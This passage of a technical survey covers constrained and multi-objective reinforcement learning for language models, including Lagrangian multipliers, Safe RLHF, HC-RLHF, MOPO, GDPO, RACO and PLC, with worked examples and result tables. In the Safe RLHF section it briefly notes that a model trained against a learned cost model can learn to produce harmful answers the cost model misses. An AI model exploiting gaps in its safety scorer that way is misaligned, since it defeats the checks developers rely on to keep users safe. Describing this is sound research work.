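where λ, the multiplier, is zero or more. For a fixed λ, the term λb is a constant, so the best policy is the one that maximizes the weighted sum V_R − λV_C. Dividing by 1 + λ turns the weights into a preference vector. For example, λ = 3 puts three quarters of the weight on avoiding the cost. The algorithm raises λ while the cost is above the limit and lowers it when there is room to spare.

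Suppose a model can earn a reward of 2√c by accepting a harm level c between 0 and 1, and the limit on c is 0.25. The best permitted choice is c = 0.25, with a reward of 1. For a given multiplier λ, the Lagrangian peaks where the reward gained from a little more harm equals the added penalty, which is where 1/√c = λ. At c = 0.25 this gives λ = 2. The multiplier is also the slope of the front at that point, so loosening the limit from 0.25 to 0.26 raises the best reward by about 0.02.

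Now suppose the reward model's scores become ten times as large, so that the reward is 20√c, while the answers themselves stay the same. With the limit in place, the best choice is still c = 0.25, and the multiplier becomes 20. If a developer had instead kept the old weight of 2, c would rise all the way to 1, because extra harm now adds at least 10 units of reward per unit of cost, far more than the weight of 2 subtracts.

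The effect of the limit depends on the units of the cost. If the cost scores became ten times as large, a limit of 0.25 would permit only c = 0.025.

### When a multiplier can stand in for the limit

For any λ, the highest value of the Lagrangian is at least as high as the best reward within the limit, because the second term never reduces the reward of a policy that meets the limit. The lowest of these upper bounds could still be higher than the best reward within the limit, and the difference is called the duality gap.

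Paternain and colleagues prove that the gap is zero if rewards are bounded, the agent can use stochastic policies, and at least one policy stays strictly within every limit. Their proof mixes occupancy measures, the same step that fills the dents in a front, to show that the best achievable reward is a concave function of the limit. For neural networks, they show that the gap can be made as small as desired if the network can approximate any policy closely enough.

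Without randomization, the gap can be large. Suppose the mining company must commit to one site and needs at least 3 units of the second mineral. Its best choice is the mixed site B, which yields 4 units of the first. With a multiplier λ on the second mineral's surplus or shortfall relative to 3 units, A scores 10 − 3λ, B scores 4 + λ and C scores 7λ. The highest score is smallest at λ = 1, where A and C both score 7, so the gap is 7 − 4 = 3. No multiplier selects B. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) proves that deterministic policies can also have a zero gap if the process is non-atomic, which roughly means that no single state has a positive probability. The agent can then use small differences between states in place of randomization.

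The requirement of room to spare also matters. In the example above, a limit of zero harm leaves no room, and the best choice for a given multiplier, c = 1/λ², approaches zero as λ grows but never reaches it. *Convergence and sample complexity of natural policy gradient primal-dual methods* (2022) calls the requirement mild, because people usually know of some policy that meets the limit comfortably. When there is room, the multiplier stays moderate. *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (2024) bounds the sum of the multipliers by one over the margin.

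Even the right multiplier may fail to produce the right policy, as on the mining company's flat front. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give another example, in which an agent moves between a base and two regions. It has to spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much as possible at the base, where it can't stay for two steps in a row. From a region, it can stay or return to the base. The agent can solve the problem by choosing at random between its two available moves at each step, which leads it to spend a third of its time in each place.

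The agent can't learn to do this from any fixed weights. If both regions give less reward than the base, the agent returns to the base every second step and spends half its time in the two regions combined, instead of two thirds. If both give more, it stays in one region forever. If one region gives more than the other, it never needs to visit the worse one. If all three places give the same reward, every policy gets the same total, so the reward doesn't favor the desired behavior over any other.

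### Multipliers that never settle

A common rule for adjusting the multiplier is

λ ← λ + η (V_C − b)

with λ set to zero if the result is negative. In the harm example, assume the model adapts fully to each new price. With a step size η of 1, the multiplier goes from 1 to 1.75, 1.83 and 1.88 and gradually approaches 2. With a step size of 10, it ends up alternating between about 1.6 and 3.0, and the harm alternates between 0.39 and 0.11. The harm averages 0.25, exactly the limit, but neither of the two models is the one the developer wanted.

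Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If an agent keeps adjusting the multipliers while it acts, its long-run averages meet the limits, and its reward comes close to the best possible when η is small. However, the agent cannot stop adjusting them and keep the latest policy. They therefore train a policy that takes the multipliers as inputs, much like a preference vector, and continue to adjust them during use. This suits a patrol robot, which can make up for time spent in the wrong place. It suits language models less well, because developers usually release one fixed model and later harmless answers do not undo a harmful one.

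In theory, the usual penalty for drifting from the reference model removes the problem of ties. With that penalty, each value of the multiplier λ has exactly one optimal model, the reference model reweighted by exp((reward − λ · cost)/β), which changes gradually with λ. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) states the corresponding zero-gap result for language models, again assuming that some model stays strictly within the limits.

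Real training is less orderly because the model adapts slowly and the algorithm estimates costs from samples. Agnihotri's *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) lists weak constraint satisfaction and unstable oscillation as common problems of Lagrangian methods. One remedy is to train against a slightly stricter limit than the real one, as in *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (2021). *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes a fixed penalty instead of an adjustable multiplier. A fixed penalty is easier to choose if it applies only to the excess over the limit. In the harm example, any such penalty of 2 or more per unit gives c = 0.25, though after the tenfold rescaling the penalty would have to be at least 20.

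### Learning the weights that meet the limits

Since a multiplier is a weight, a program that adjusts it is searching for a preference vector. *A Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Framework* (Huang, Abdolmaleki and colleagues, 2022) builds on this connection with Learning Preferences and Policies in Parallel (LP3), which treats the reward and the costs as separate objectives. (Sandy Huang's team is separate from the one that trained the humanoid walking styles.) LP3 trains a policy for the current preference vector and, in parallel, changes the vector until the policy meets the limits. In the harm example, the search would end at (1/3, 2/3), or at (1/21, 20/21) after the tenfold rescaling.

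The ordinary Lagrangian method is one instance of this framework. Developers can use other multi-objective algorithms to train the policy or other rules to set the preferences, and Huang and colleagues report that some of these combinations perform better. One version learns a set of policies that satisfy the constraints, which is useful when nobody knows the exact limit beforehand. A robot maker could train the set first and pick a policy once a regulator has decided how much force is acceptable.

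Other methods enforce limits without learning weights. C-MORL uses a logarithmic penalty to keep the other returns above a threshold. The algorithm in *Safe and Balanced* (2024) checks the constraints at each step and, if one is violated, follows only that constraint's gradient. The paper reports that, on simulated robots, this algorithm balances reward and violations better than LP3.

### Safe RLHF: separate judgments and a cost with a meaningful zero

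*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied the Lagrangian method to language models. Its annotators follow the labeling scheme of *BeaverTails* (2023). They first mark each answer as safe or unsafe, and an answer counts as safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence or privacy violations. They then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, separately for helpfulness and harmlessness.

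If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful and a refusal is less harmful. Separate questions about helpfulness and safety let an annotator record both judgments. Annotators agreed with each other more often on these questions (69% for helpfulness and 67% for safety) than on a single overall preference (62%).

The helpfulness comparisons train an ordinary reward model. The harmlessness comparisons train a cost model, which gives higher scores to more harmful answers. Comparisons alone leave the zero point of a score arbitrary, and a limit would then have no fixed meaning. Dai and colleagues solve this by adding the safety labels to the loss:

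loss = −log σ(C(worse) − C(better)) − log σ(s_worse · C(worse)) − log σ(s_better · C(better))

Here C is the cost score, "worse" is the more harmful answer, σ converts a number into a probability, and s is +1 for an answer marked unsafe and −1 for one marked safe. The first term trains the model to give the more harmful answer a higher score. The other two push the scores of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it. The model gives an answer with a score of 2 an 88% probability of being unsafe.

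Training then repeats four steps:

1. The language model answers a batch of prompts.
2. The reward model and the cost model score every answer.
3. PPO updates the language model to increase (reward − λ · cost)/(1 + λ), with a penalty for drifting from the reference model.
4. The program compares a moving average of the cost with the limit and updates the multiplier.

The last step works on the logarithm of the multiplier, which keeps it positive:

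log λ ← log λ + α λ (average cost − limit)

In the first round, α was 0.01, λ started at 1 and the limit was 0. If the average cost is 2, λ rises to about 1.02. The size of each update depends on λ itself, so a small multiplier rises slowly. At λ = 0.1, the same excess raises it by only 0.0002, a hundredth as much. A model that has been safe for a long time, and so has a small λ, could therefore become considerably more harmful before λ rises much.

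### Three rounds of training

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model with seven billion parameters, and ran the whole process three times. In each round, they collected new answers and judgments, trained new reward and cost models, and continued training the language model from where the previous round ended. Before the second and third rounds, they also attacked the model with prompts designed to make it misbehave and added the successful ones to the training data. These two rounds used a stricter limit of −3.

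On the evaluation prompts, annotators marked 53.08% of Alpaca's answers as harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. When human judges compared the models' answers, the final model's Elo rating was 364 points higher than Alpaca's for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, judges would prefer the final model's answer about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness. With GPT-4 as the judge, the gains were 245 points for helpfulness and 268 for harmlessness.

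These gains came from new prompts and new judgments as well as from the limit. To isolate the effect of the changing multiplier, Dai and colleagues trained models with the weight on the cost fixed at seven different values, from 0.01 to 100. In GPT-4's evaluations, the extreme weights improved one quality but worsened the other, and even the moderate weights of 1 and 2 did worse than Safe RLHF.

A multiplier that settles at some value leads to the same optimum as a fixed weight of that value, so this result needs an explanation. The best weight may have fallen between two of the weights tested, for example between 2 and 5. Changing the weight during training may also help PPO reach a better model, but the experiment does not separate these two explanations.

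*Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to multimodal models, which handle more than text. It reports improvements of about 34% in both safety and helpfulness.

The limit applies to the cost model's score, which can be wrong. In the second and third rounds, the cost model correctly classified about 85% of test answers as safe or unsafe. A language model trained against the cost model can learn to produce the kinds of harmful answers it misses. Some failures are also hard to label. When asked for the ideal murder weapon, the first-round model declined to answer but then discussed which weapons would suit which situation. New judgments in each round help correct such errors, but attackers can keep looking for others.

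### An average leaves room for rare, severe harm

Dai and colleagues originally wanted every answer to have a cost of zero or less, but they considered this too difficult to guarantee with reinforcement learning and limited the average cost instead. Suppose 95% of a model's answers have a cost of −1 and 5% have a cost of 19. The average is zero, so the model meets the limit even though one answer in twenty is extremely harmful. A stricter limit reduces the problem, but very safe answers can still offset dangerous ones. *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (2025) treats even infrequent dangerous outputs as unacceptable for general-purpose language models.

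Developers can also set limits aimed at the worst cases. They can limit how often the cost exceeds a threshold, limit the average cost of the worst few percent of cases, or forbid every violation. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) handles all three with one technique. The agent tracks its accumulated cost, and training penalizes runs that exceed the limit. Different finite penalties produce the first two limits, and an infinite penalty produces the third.

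For a language model, penalizing only costs above zero would prevent the offsetting in the example, because an answer with a cost of −1 would earn no credit. But a model that samples its answers usually gives every possible text some probability, however small, so training alone can't completely rule out harmful answers. Dai and colleagues recommend additional checks before and after the model answers.

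The average also runs over prompts, so a model that is very safe on common topics can meet the limit even if it is dangerous on a rare one. Limiting the average cost separately for each prompt would prevent this. The Lagrangian method would then need a multiplier for every prompt, or a network that predicts one, and would still have to work on prompts not seen in training.

Recent work has tried other ways to strengthen the limit. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes RAD, a 2026 method that constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of its average. In the simplest form of this constraint, the new model may not exceed any cost level more often than a comparison model does. The paper's own method, LARA, avoids retraining the language model by applying the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates its answer, but the constrained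 problem it starts from still limits only the average cost.

### A limit with a stated confidence

A measured average cost can also fall below the limit by luck. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) introduces HC-RLHF, which adds a statistical test for this before release. The method sets aside some prompts for the test and trains on the rest. During training, it requires the average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation to stay within the limit, so that the model is likely to pass the test.

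The trained model then answers the held-out prompts, and the program calculates an upper bound on its true average cost:

upper bound = measured average + t · (standard deviation)/√m

Here m is the number of held-out prompts and t depends on the chosen confidence, about 1.28 for 90%. Suppose the limit is 0, the measured average is −0.05 and the standard deviation is 2. With 4,000 prompts, the upper bound is about −0.01 and the model passes, but with 1,000 it is about 0.03 and the model fails. When the model fails, the program returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can collect more data or go back to an older model. If the test's assumptions hold, the probability of releasing a model that breaks the limit is at most 10%.

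Chittepu and colleagues ran the full procedure 30 times on a model with 1.5 billion parameters and never released an unsafe model. This is consistent with the guarantee, though a method with a true failure rate of 10% would also pass all 30 runs about 4% of the time. On a model with three billion parameters, they tried five limits between 0 and −12, once each. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. GPT-4 rated HC-RLHF's answers more helpful than Safe RLHF's in 55% of 100 comparisons and less helpful in 30%. For harmlessness, the figures were 46% and 29%.

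The guarantee covers only the average cost, as scored by the learned cost model, on prompts like those in the test. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee weakens if users change how they phrase requests, as attackers do. They also left the safety labels out of the cost model's loss, so adding 5 to every cost score would not change the loss, but it could make a model that passes at a limit of 0 fail. The test therefore gives a precise confidence that a model meets the limit, but it is unclear how much actual harm that limit allows.

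### MOPO: limits on win rates

In *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2025) avoid arbitrary scores by stating limits in terms of comparison data. Their method, MOPO, trains without a reward or cost model. For each objective, it uses a win rate, the probability that a judge prefers the model's answer to an alternative answer to the same prompt. It maximizes the win rate for a primary objective while keeping the others above stated minimums. A minimum of 0.6 for harmlessness means judges should find the model's answers less harmful than the alternatives at least 60% of the time. This number has a clear meaning, but it depends on the alternatives, because a harmful answer can win against a worse one.

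With one secondary objective, the optimal model gives an answer y a probability proportional to

π_ref(y) · exp( (p(y) + λ q(y)) / τ )

where p and q are the answer's win rates on the primary and secondary objectives and τ is the price of drifting from the reference model. Suppose τ is 0.5 and two answers have win rates of (0.8, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.7). At λ = 0, the formula favors the first answer by a factor of 1.5. At λ = 1, it favors the second by the same factor. MOPO uses these factors to decide how strongly the language model should imitate each answer in the data, and it raises λ when the secondary win rate is too low.

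Win rates estimated from limited data can be too high, so MOPO requires a pessimistic estimate to meet the minimum. It gets this estimate by reweighting the data to make the secondary objective look worse, while keeping the reweighted data within a fixed distance of the original. This resembles HC-RLHF's upper bound but has no stated confidence level.

The practical version periodically resets each minimum to a fraction of what an earlier version of the model achieved. Agnihotri and colleagues say this is because suitable values are unknown in practice. If the fraction is 0.9 and the model falls to the minimum each time, ten resets can reduce the minimum to 35% of its original value. C-MORL uses a similar rule to deliberately move along the Pareto front. For a safety requirement, a developer would need to add a minimum that stays fixed.

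The table shows results for phi-1.5, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters. Each cell gives the normalized scores for the primary and secondary objectives, averaged over five runs. Higher scores are better. PARM is a single model that takes a preference vector as an input. The scores for PARM and Rewards-in-Context are from the best preference vector tried.

| Primary and secondary objective | Rewards-in-Context | PARM | MOPO |
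|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful, harmless | 0.23, 0.21 | 0.28, 0.24 | 0.29, 0.26 |
| Humorous, harmless | 0.31, 0.27 | 0.33, 0.32 | 0.37, 0.36 |
| Summaries: no invented facts, faithful | 0.40, 0.37 | 0.39, 0.41 | 0.42, 0.39 |
| Summaries: preferred by readers, faithful | 0.39, 0.36 | 0.47, 0.49 | 0.47, 0.45 |

MOPO beats Rewards-in-Context on both objectives in every row, but all its leads over PARM are within one standard deviation. In the last row, PARM matches MOPO on the primary objective and beats it on the secondary one. When Agnihotri and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on three objectives, MOPO scored higher than PARM on helpfulness (0.39 against 0.31) and humor (0.22 against 0.17), but lower on harmlessness (0.17 against 0.23).

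## Several rewards in one training run: GDPO and conflict-aware updates

Many developers release one model and don't need to offer a choice of trade-offs, but they still train it on several rewards, such as correct answers, the right format, brevity and safety. According to *GDPO* (Shih-Yang Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026), most of them add the rewards together and train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. The paper's example of a model with several rewards is DeepSeek-V3.2, whose developers combined rewards for correct outcomes and consistent language with penalties for length.

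### Standardizing the total

GRPO is a version of PPO without a critic. For each prompt, the model samples a group of answers, and the program adds up the rewards of each one. It then compares every answer with its own group:

advantage = (answer's total − group average) / group standard deviation

Every token in the answer gets this advantage, and PPO's clipped update does the rest.

Dividing by the standard deviation removes information about how far apart the total rewards are. Suppose the model writes two answers, each scored 0 or 1 on two rewards. If the answers' totals are 0 and 1, their advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, the advantages are the same, even though the second answer is now better on both rewards instead of one.

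GDPO, the method of Liu and colleagues, standardizes each reward within the group first and then adds up the results.

| Two answers, two rewards | GRPO | GRPO without the division | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| One is better on one reward (totals 0 and 1) | ±0.71 | ±0.5 | ±0.71 |
| One is better on both (totals 0 and 2) | ±0.71 | ±1 | ±1.41 |
| Each is better on one (totals 1 and 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

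An answer that wins on both rewards now gets twice the signal. GDPO then standardizes the sums over the whole batch of prompts, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger. Without this step, some training runs failed to converge.

Liu and colleagues also count how many different advantage values each method can produce, and GDPO produces the most. One of their examples is wrong, however. In it, three answers each have a total reward of 1, two by satisfying only the first reward and one by satisfying only the second. Each reward is 1 exactly where the other is 0, so the standardized scores cancel and GDPO gives no signal, although they say it does.

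More distinct values are not always better, either. A developer who weights two rewards equally has decided that answers with equal totals are equally good, and a weighted sum is supposed to ignore any other difference between their rewards. Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026), in *BalCapRL*, prove that under GRPO an answer's advantage depends on its rewards only through their total, but they treat this as a loss of information.

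A stronger argument for GDPO comes from conflicting rewards. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning*, a 2026 paper on answering questions about images, points out that opposing rewards can shrink the standard deviation of the total almost to zero. If two answers score (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.91), their totals are 1.00 and 1.01. GRPO turns this trivial gap into advantages of ±0.71, while GDPO gives both answers an advantage of zero.

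### Tool calling, math and code

Liu and colleagues compared the two methods on three kinds of task. For tool calling, they trained two Qwen2.5 models on 4,000 examples, with one reward for calling the right tools and another for the output format. For math, they trained three models on 40,000 competition problems, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. In the table, each cell gives the accuracy, followed by the share of answers in the right format (tool calling) or within the length limit (math). AIME is a difficult high-school math competition.

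| Task and model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 17.9%, 4.7% | 30.2%, 76.3% | 32.8%, 80.7% |
| Tool calling, Qwen2.5-3B | 31.9%, 58.4% | 39.2%, 81.6% | 40.9%, 82.2% |
| AIME, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8%, 8.5% | 23.1%, 89.2% | 29.4%, 93.5% |
| AIME, DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4%, 14.4% | 50.2%, 97.9% | 53.1%, 99.8% |
| AIME, Qwen3-4B | 63.7%, 28.7% | 54.6%, 97.5% | 56.9%, 99.9% |

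GDPO is ahead on both measures in every row. Across all five math benchmarks and three models, it kept more answers within the limit in all 15 comparisons but was more accurate in only ten, with one tie. Some gains are small. The 2.3-point gain for Qwen3-4B on AIME 2024 is less than one problem out of 30. The tool-calling figures are averages over five training runs, while the math figures appear to come from single runs.

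On coding problems with two rewards, GDPO raised the share of tests passed by 1 to 3 percentage points. When Liu and colleagues added a third reward for code that runs without errors, the two methods had about equal pass rates, but GDPO's programs had fewer bugs and its answers broke the length limit less often.

The GDPO paper also tests GRPO without the division by the standard deviation, a variant that DeepSeek-V3.2 uses. On the 1.5-billion-parameter tool-calling model, this variant learned to call tools about as well as GRPO, but 0% of its answers had the correct format. The correctness reward ranges from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1, so format has little influence on the total. Ordinary GRPO may have coped better because, on prompts where the answers differ only in format, the division scales that small difference up to the same size as larger reward differences on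 other prompts.

### How standardizing changes the weights

Dividing a reward by its standard deviation is the same as changing its weight. So GDPO gives a large weight to a reward on which the answers rarely differ, and the developer doesn't see this happen.

Suppose a model gives a group of 16 answers to a math problem, with equal weights on correctness and length. Eight answers are correct, and one of these is too long. All the wrong answers are short. The standard deviation is 0.52 for correctness and 0.25 for length, so GDPO multiplies differences in correctness by 1.9 and differences in length by 4. This changes the equal weights to roughly 0.33 for correctness and 0.67 for length.

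| Answer | Plain total | GRPO | GDPO | GDPO, length counts only if correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 2 | 1.10 | 1.22 | 2.07 |
| Correct but too long | 1 | −0.85 | −2.78 | 0.11 |
| Wrong but short | 1 | −0.85 | −0.72 | −1.82 |

A correct long answer and a wrong short one get the same total when the rewards are simply added, but GDPO penalizes the correct one almost four times as much.

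The effective weights also vary from prompt to prompt and change as the model improves. A reward has no influence when all 16 answers satisfy it but a large influence when only 15 do. Because of these shifting weights, training generally does not settle at the point on the Pareto front that the stated weights would select.

GRPO divides all the rewards for a prompt by the same number, so it keeps their relative weights within that prompt, but it still changes the balance between prompts. If all 16 answers to a hard problem are wrong, their rewards differ only because of length, and GRPO enlarges that difference just as GDPO does. This may partly explain why, with both methods, the models learned to stay within the length limit in the first 100 steps while their accuracy fell.

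GRPO and GDPO therefore optimize for different trade-offs even with the same stated weights, so one run of each cannot show which has the better Pareto front. Liu and colleagues varied the weight on length from 1 down to 0.25 for the 7-billion-parameter model. GDPO kept the better trade-off throughout, but changing the weight was a poor way to control it. Lowering the weight to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how many answers were too long, and only 0.25 had a clear effect on AIME. They attribute this to the length reward being much easier to earn.

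### Noisy rewards

The math rewards are exact because a program can check the answer, but a learned reward model is noisy. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* that dividing by the standard deviation helps when rewards are reliable and hurts when they are noisy and tightly clustered. If a reward model scores two equally good answers 2.00 and 2.02, for example, standardizing gives them advantages of ±0.71, as large as if the scores had been 0 and 4, so the language model learns from noise.

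Their method, DARLING, multiplies a quality score by a measure of how much an answer differs from the others in its group. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on everyday requests and measured its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which another model judges the answers. Removing the division raised the win rate from 51.6% to 55.2% for DARLING, and from 48.7% to 52.6% for training on quality alone. Removing it made little difference on math with exact rewards.

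GDPO normalizes each reward separately within a group, so a noisy reward whose scores barely vary gets as much influence as a reliable one. A developer could avoid this by dividing each reward by a typical scale measured over many prompts, as Terekhov and Gulcehre do in their version of PPO. This makes rewards with different units comparable without magnifying every small difference within a group.

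Later tests mostly support standardizing each reward separately when scales differ widely. Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026), in *Two is better than one*, trained models on math without correct answers. One reward was the share of sampled answers that agreed with each other, and the other was the model's confidence in its own words. When they added the two before standardizing, confidence dominated the updates by about a factor of ten and accuracy suffered. Standardizing each reward first helped, but the model still degenerated after about 240 steps. They prevented this by adding a penalty on the small share of tokens that were making its output too uniform. A better choice of fixed weights might also have corrected the imbalance between the rewards.

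Ye and colleagues at Apple applied GDPO to image captioning, with continuous scores for precision, coverage and language quality. They report that it beat GRPO. The largest gains they highlight, such as a rise from 23.0 to 36.6 on one caption benchmark for LLaVA-1.5-7B, are measured against the original model and come from the whole training recipe, not GDPO alone.

Other work questions how general the benefit is. *CorrGRPO* (2026) replaces GRPO's denominator with one based on the correlations between rewards. Adding it to GDPO changes only the size of the update, and the paper claims that the two are compatible, not that combining them helps in general. *SAW* (2026) instead adjusts the reward weights during training, motivated by a tool-calling run in which correctness leveled off early while format was still changing.

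The clearest negative report is *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of annotated training logs. Four variants of GDPO failed to beat a baseline in which the other rewards counted only for correct answers. The report attributes this to the standardization letting the other rewards outweigh correctness, which fits the example of the 16 answers. But one variant was unstable and another ran out of memory, so this was not a clean comparison.

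### Making one reward depend on another

Liu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about secondary rewards. They changed the length reward so that only correct answers could earn it. In the group of 16, the correct long answer then gets a slightly positive advantage and the wrong short answers get a clearly negative one, as the last column of the table shows.

This change did more for accuracy than adjusting the weights. With GDPO, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the 55.4% it had before training. The share of answers over the limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%, still far below the original 85.6%. GRPO with the same reward reached only 53.3%, with 29.2% over the limit. The share of long answers also rose steadily as Liu and colleagues lowered the weight on length, which made the weight a usable control.

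Research teams at AI developers have made different choices here. At Apple, Ye and colleagues standardize each reward and set the language score to zero unless the caption's length is close enough to that of a reference caption. Li and colleagues, mostly at Meta, multiply their two rewards, so an answer of zero quality gets no reward for being unusual. Standardizing the two rewards and then adding them worked nearly as well, with a win rate on AlpacaEval of 53.2%, compared with 55.2% for multiplying, and similar results elsewhere. They preferred multiplication partly because it leaves no weights to tune.

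### RACO: correcting the weighted gradient

None of these methods checks whether the rewards' gradients conflict. RACO, introduced in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), does this and trains directly on comparison data. The data contain a separate judgment for each objective of which of two answers is better, and DPO turns each objective's judgments into a loss.

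RACO builds on conflict-averse gradient descent, a relative of the smallest-norm method that stays close to the user's weights. Each step works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient gᵢ of every loss and their weighted sum, g₀ = w₁g₁ + … + w_M g_M.
2. Among all directions within a distance of c‖g₀‖ from g₀, look for the one that most improves the worst-off objective. The solution adds to g₀ a mixture of the gradients with weights pᵢ.
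3. Reduce every pᵢ that exceeds the user's weight wᵢ to wᵢ.
4. Rescale the mixture to length c‖g₀‖, add it to g₀, and step against the result.

The third step is new. Suppose the user's weights are (0.8, 0.2), but the correction puts 0.3 on the first objective and 0.7 on the second. Clipping reduces these weights to (0.3, 0.2), so the second objective's share of the correction falls from 70% to 40%. If the correction had put everything on the second objective, clipping would have no net effect, because the rescaling restores the original length.

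The correction reduces conflict but does not always remove it. For the earlier directions of improvement, (4, 0) and (−1, 1), with weights (0.8, 0.2), the weighted sum is (3, 0.2). Moving in that direction changes the second objective at a rate of −2.8. With c = 0.4, RACO instead moves along about (2.15, 1.05), and the second objective still gets worse, but at a rate of only −1.1.

Chen and colleagues prove that, with c below 1 and a small enough step size, any point where training settles is Pareto stationary and is also a stationary point of the ordinary weighted loss. The second property means that the weights still matter, which is an advantage over the smallest-norm method. RACO therefore settles at the same kind of solution as plain weighted training, so any improvement has to come from the path it takes there. The bound has no term for sampling noise, though real training uses small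 batches. A second theorem shows that, with two objectives, clipping never weakens the guaranteed progress on the weighted loss relative to the unclipped method. It does not compare RACO with plain weighted training.

The experiments used models from the Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families with four to eight billion parameters. The baselines were AMoPO, which also trains on comparison data without reward models, and a weighted sum of DPO losses. For one test, Chen and colleagues took 92,858 pairs of Reddit summaries and counted the shorter summary as the winner on conciseness. The shorter summary was the worse one in 60% of the pairs. At the start of training with equal weights, the gradients of the two losses cancel exactly on those pairs, so the model learns mainly from pairs where the better summary is also the shorter one.

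RACO had the outermost Pareto front for quality and conciseness on both models tested. With a weight of 0.8 on quality, it was the only method that also strengthened Llama's preference for concise summaries. On BeaverTails, GPT-5.1 judged the answers, giving priority to harmlessness. When helpfulness had a weight of 0.8, RACO won 53% to 77% of comparisons, depending on the model and baseline. With more weight on harmlessness, some win rates fell below 50%, and the lowest reported was 43%. Chen and colleagues explain that in these cases RACO gives up a little harmlessness for much more helpfulness.

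The RACO paper sets c to 0.4, 0.7 or 0.8, depending on the model. With c = 0, RACO is the same as the weighted-sum-of-losses baseline, so it has one more setting to tune. This extra tuning may account for part of its lead.

### Pareto-Lenient Consensus: ignoring some of the objections

Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) take almost the opposite view in *Beyond Compromise*, arguing that methods which avoid conflict stop too early, at compromises where every update direction hurts some objective, even though a temporary loss on one objective might lead to a solution that is better for all. Their method, Pareto-Lenient Consensus (PLC), therefore ignores some of these losses.

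PLC uses PPO with a critic that predicts each reward separately, so every token has one advantage Aₖ per objective. When Aₖ is negative, the program checks how much the other objectives gain:

Sₖ = Σ wⱼAⱼ / ‖w‖, with the sum and the length ‖w‖ taken over the other objectives

If Sₖ is zero or more, it multiplies the negative advantage by

mₖ = 2 / (1 + exp(Sₖ/τ))

This factor is 1 when the others gain nothing and approaches 0 as their gain grows. In all other cases it is 1. PPO then trains on the sum of wₖmₖAₖ.

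With two objectives, the user's weight cancels out of Sₖ, leaving only the other objective's advantage. Suppose harmlessness has a weight of 0.9 and helpfulness 0.1, and a token has advantages of −1 for harmlessness and 0.3 for helpfulness. The ordinary weighted advantage is −0.87, so training would make the token much less likely. With τ = 0.05, one of the values that worked best in the paper, PLC shrinks the harmlessness term almost to zero and the total becomes +0.03. Training then makes the token more likely, despite its large negative advantage on the objective the user cares about most. Constrained training would better suit a developer who needs a minimum level of safety.

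Tan and colleagues prove that PLC's update doesn't vanish where the weighted gradients cancel, provided the gaining side is dominant. But gradients also cancel at good compromises on the front, and the theorem doesn't distinguish these from traps. They also prove that PLC's updates eventually vanish, assuming that the gains that trigger the leniency fade as training converges. This assumption is doubtful for a model that samples its answers. If the mining company picks a site by tossing a coin, site A is always better than average for one mineral and worse for the other, however long the company trains. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the leniency may stay active for a long time and suggest phasing it out on a schedule.

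PLC was tested on Llama-3.1-8B against rewarded soups, Rewards-in-Context and GAPO, which applies the smallest-norm method to language models. The table shows helpfulness and harmlessness scores on HH-RLHF with equal weights, as judged by DeepSeek-V3.2.

| Method | Judge: helpful | Judge: harmless | Judge: average | Reward models: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 4.03 | 8.33 | 6.18 | 0.29 |
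| Rewards-in-Context | 4.41 | 8.56 | 6.49 | 0.66 |
| GAPO | 5.18 | 8.87 | 7.03 | 0.75 |
| PLC | 5.71 | 9.28 | 7.49 | 0.89 |

PLC led on every measure, and its hypervolume on BeaverTails was about 32% larger than that of Rewards-in-Context. Without the leniency, the same training leveled off at lower rewards. But a model trained on only one of the two rewards averaged 7.13 with the judge, higher than GAPO, so the judge's average is a weak test of how well a method balances objectives. Results were also erratic across values of τ, with a combined reward on humor and helpfulness of 2.72 at τ = 0.05, 1.66 at 0.5 and 2.38 at 1. These swings may reflect variation between training runs. The spreads that Tan and colleagues report for their main results cover only differences between test prompts.
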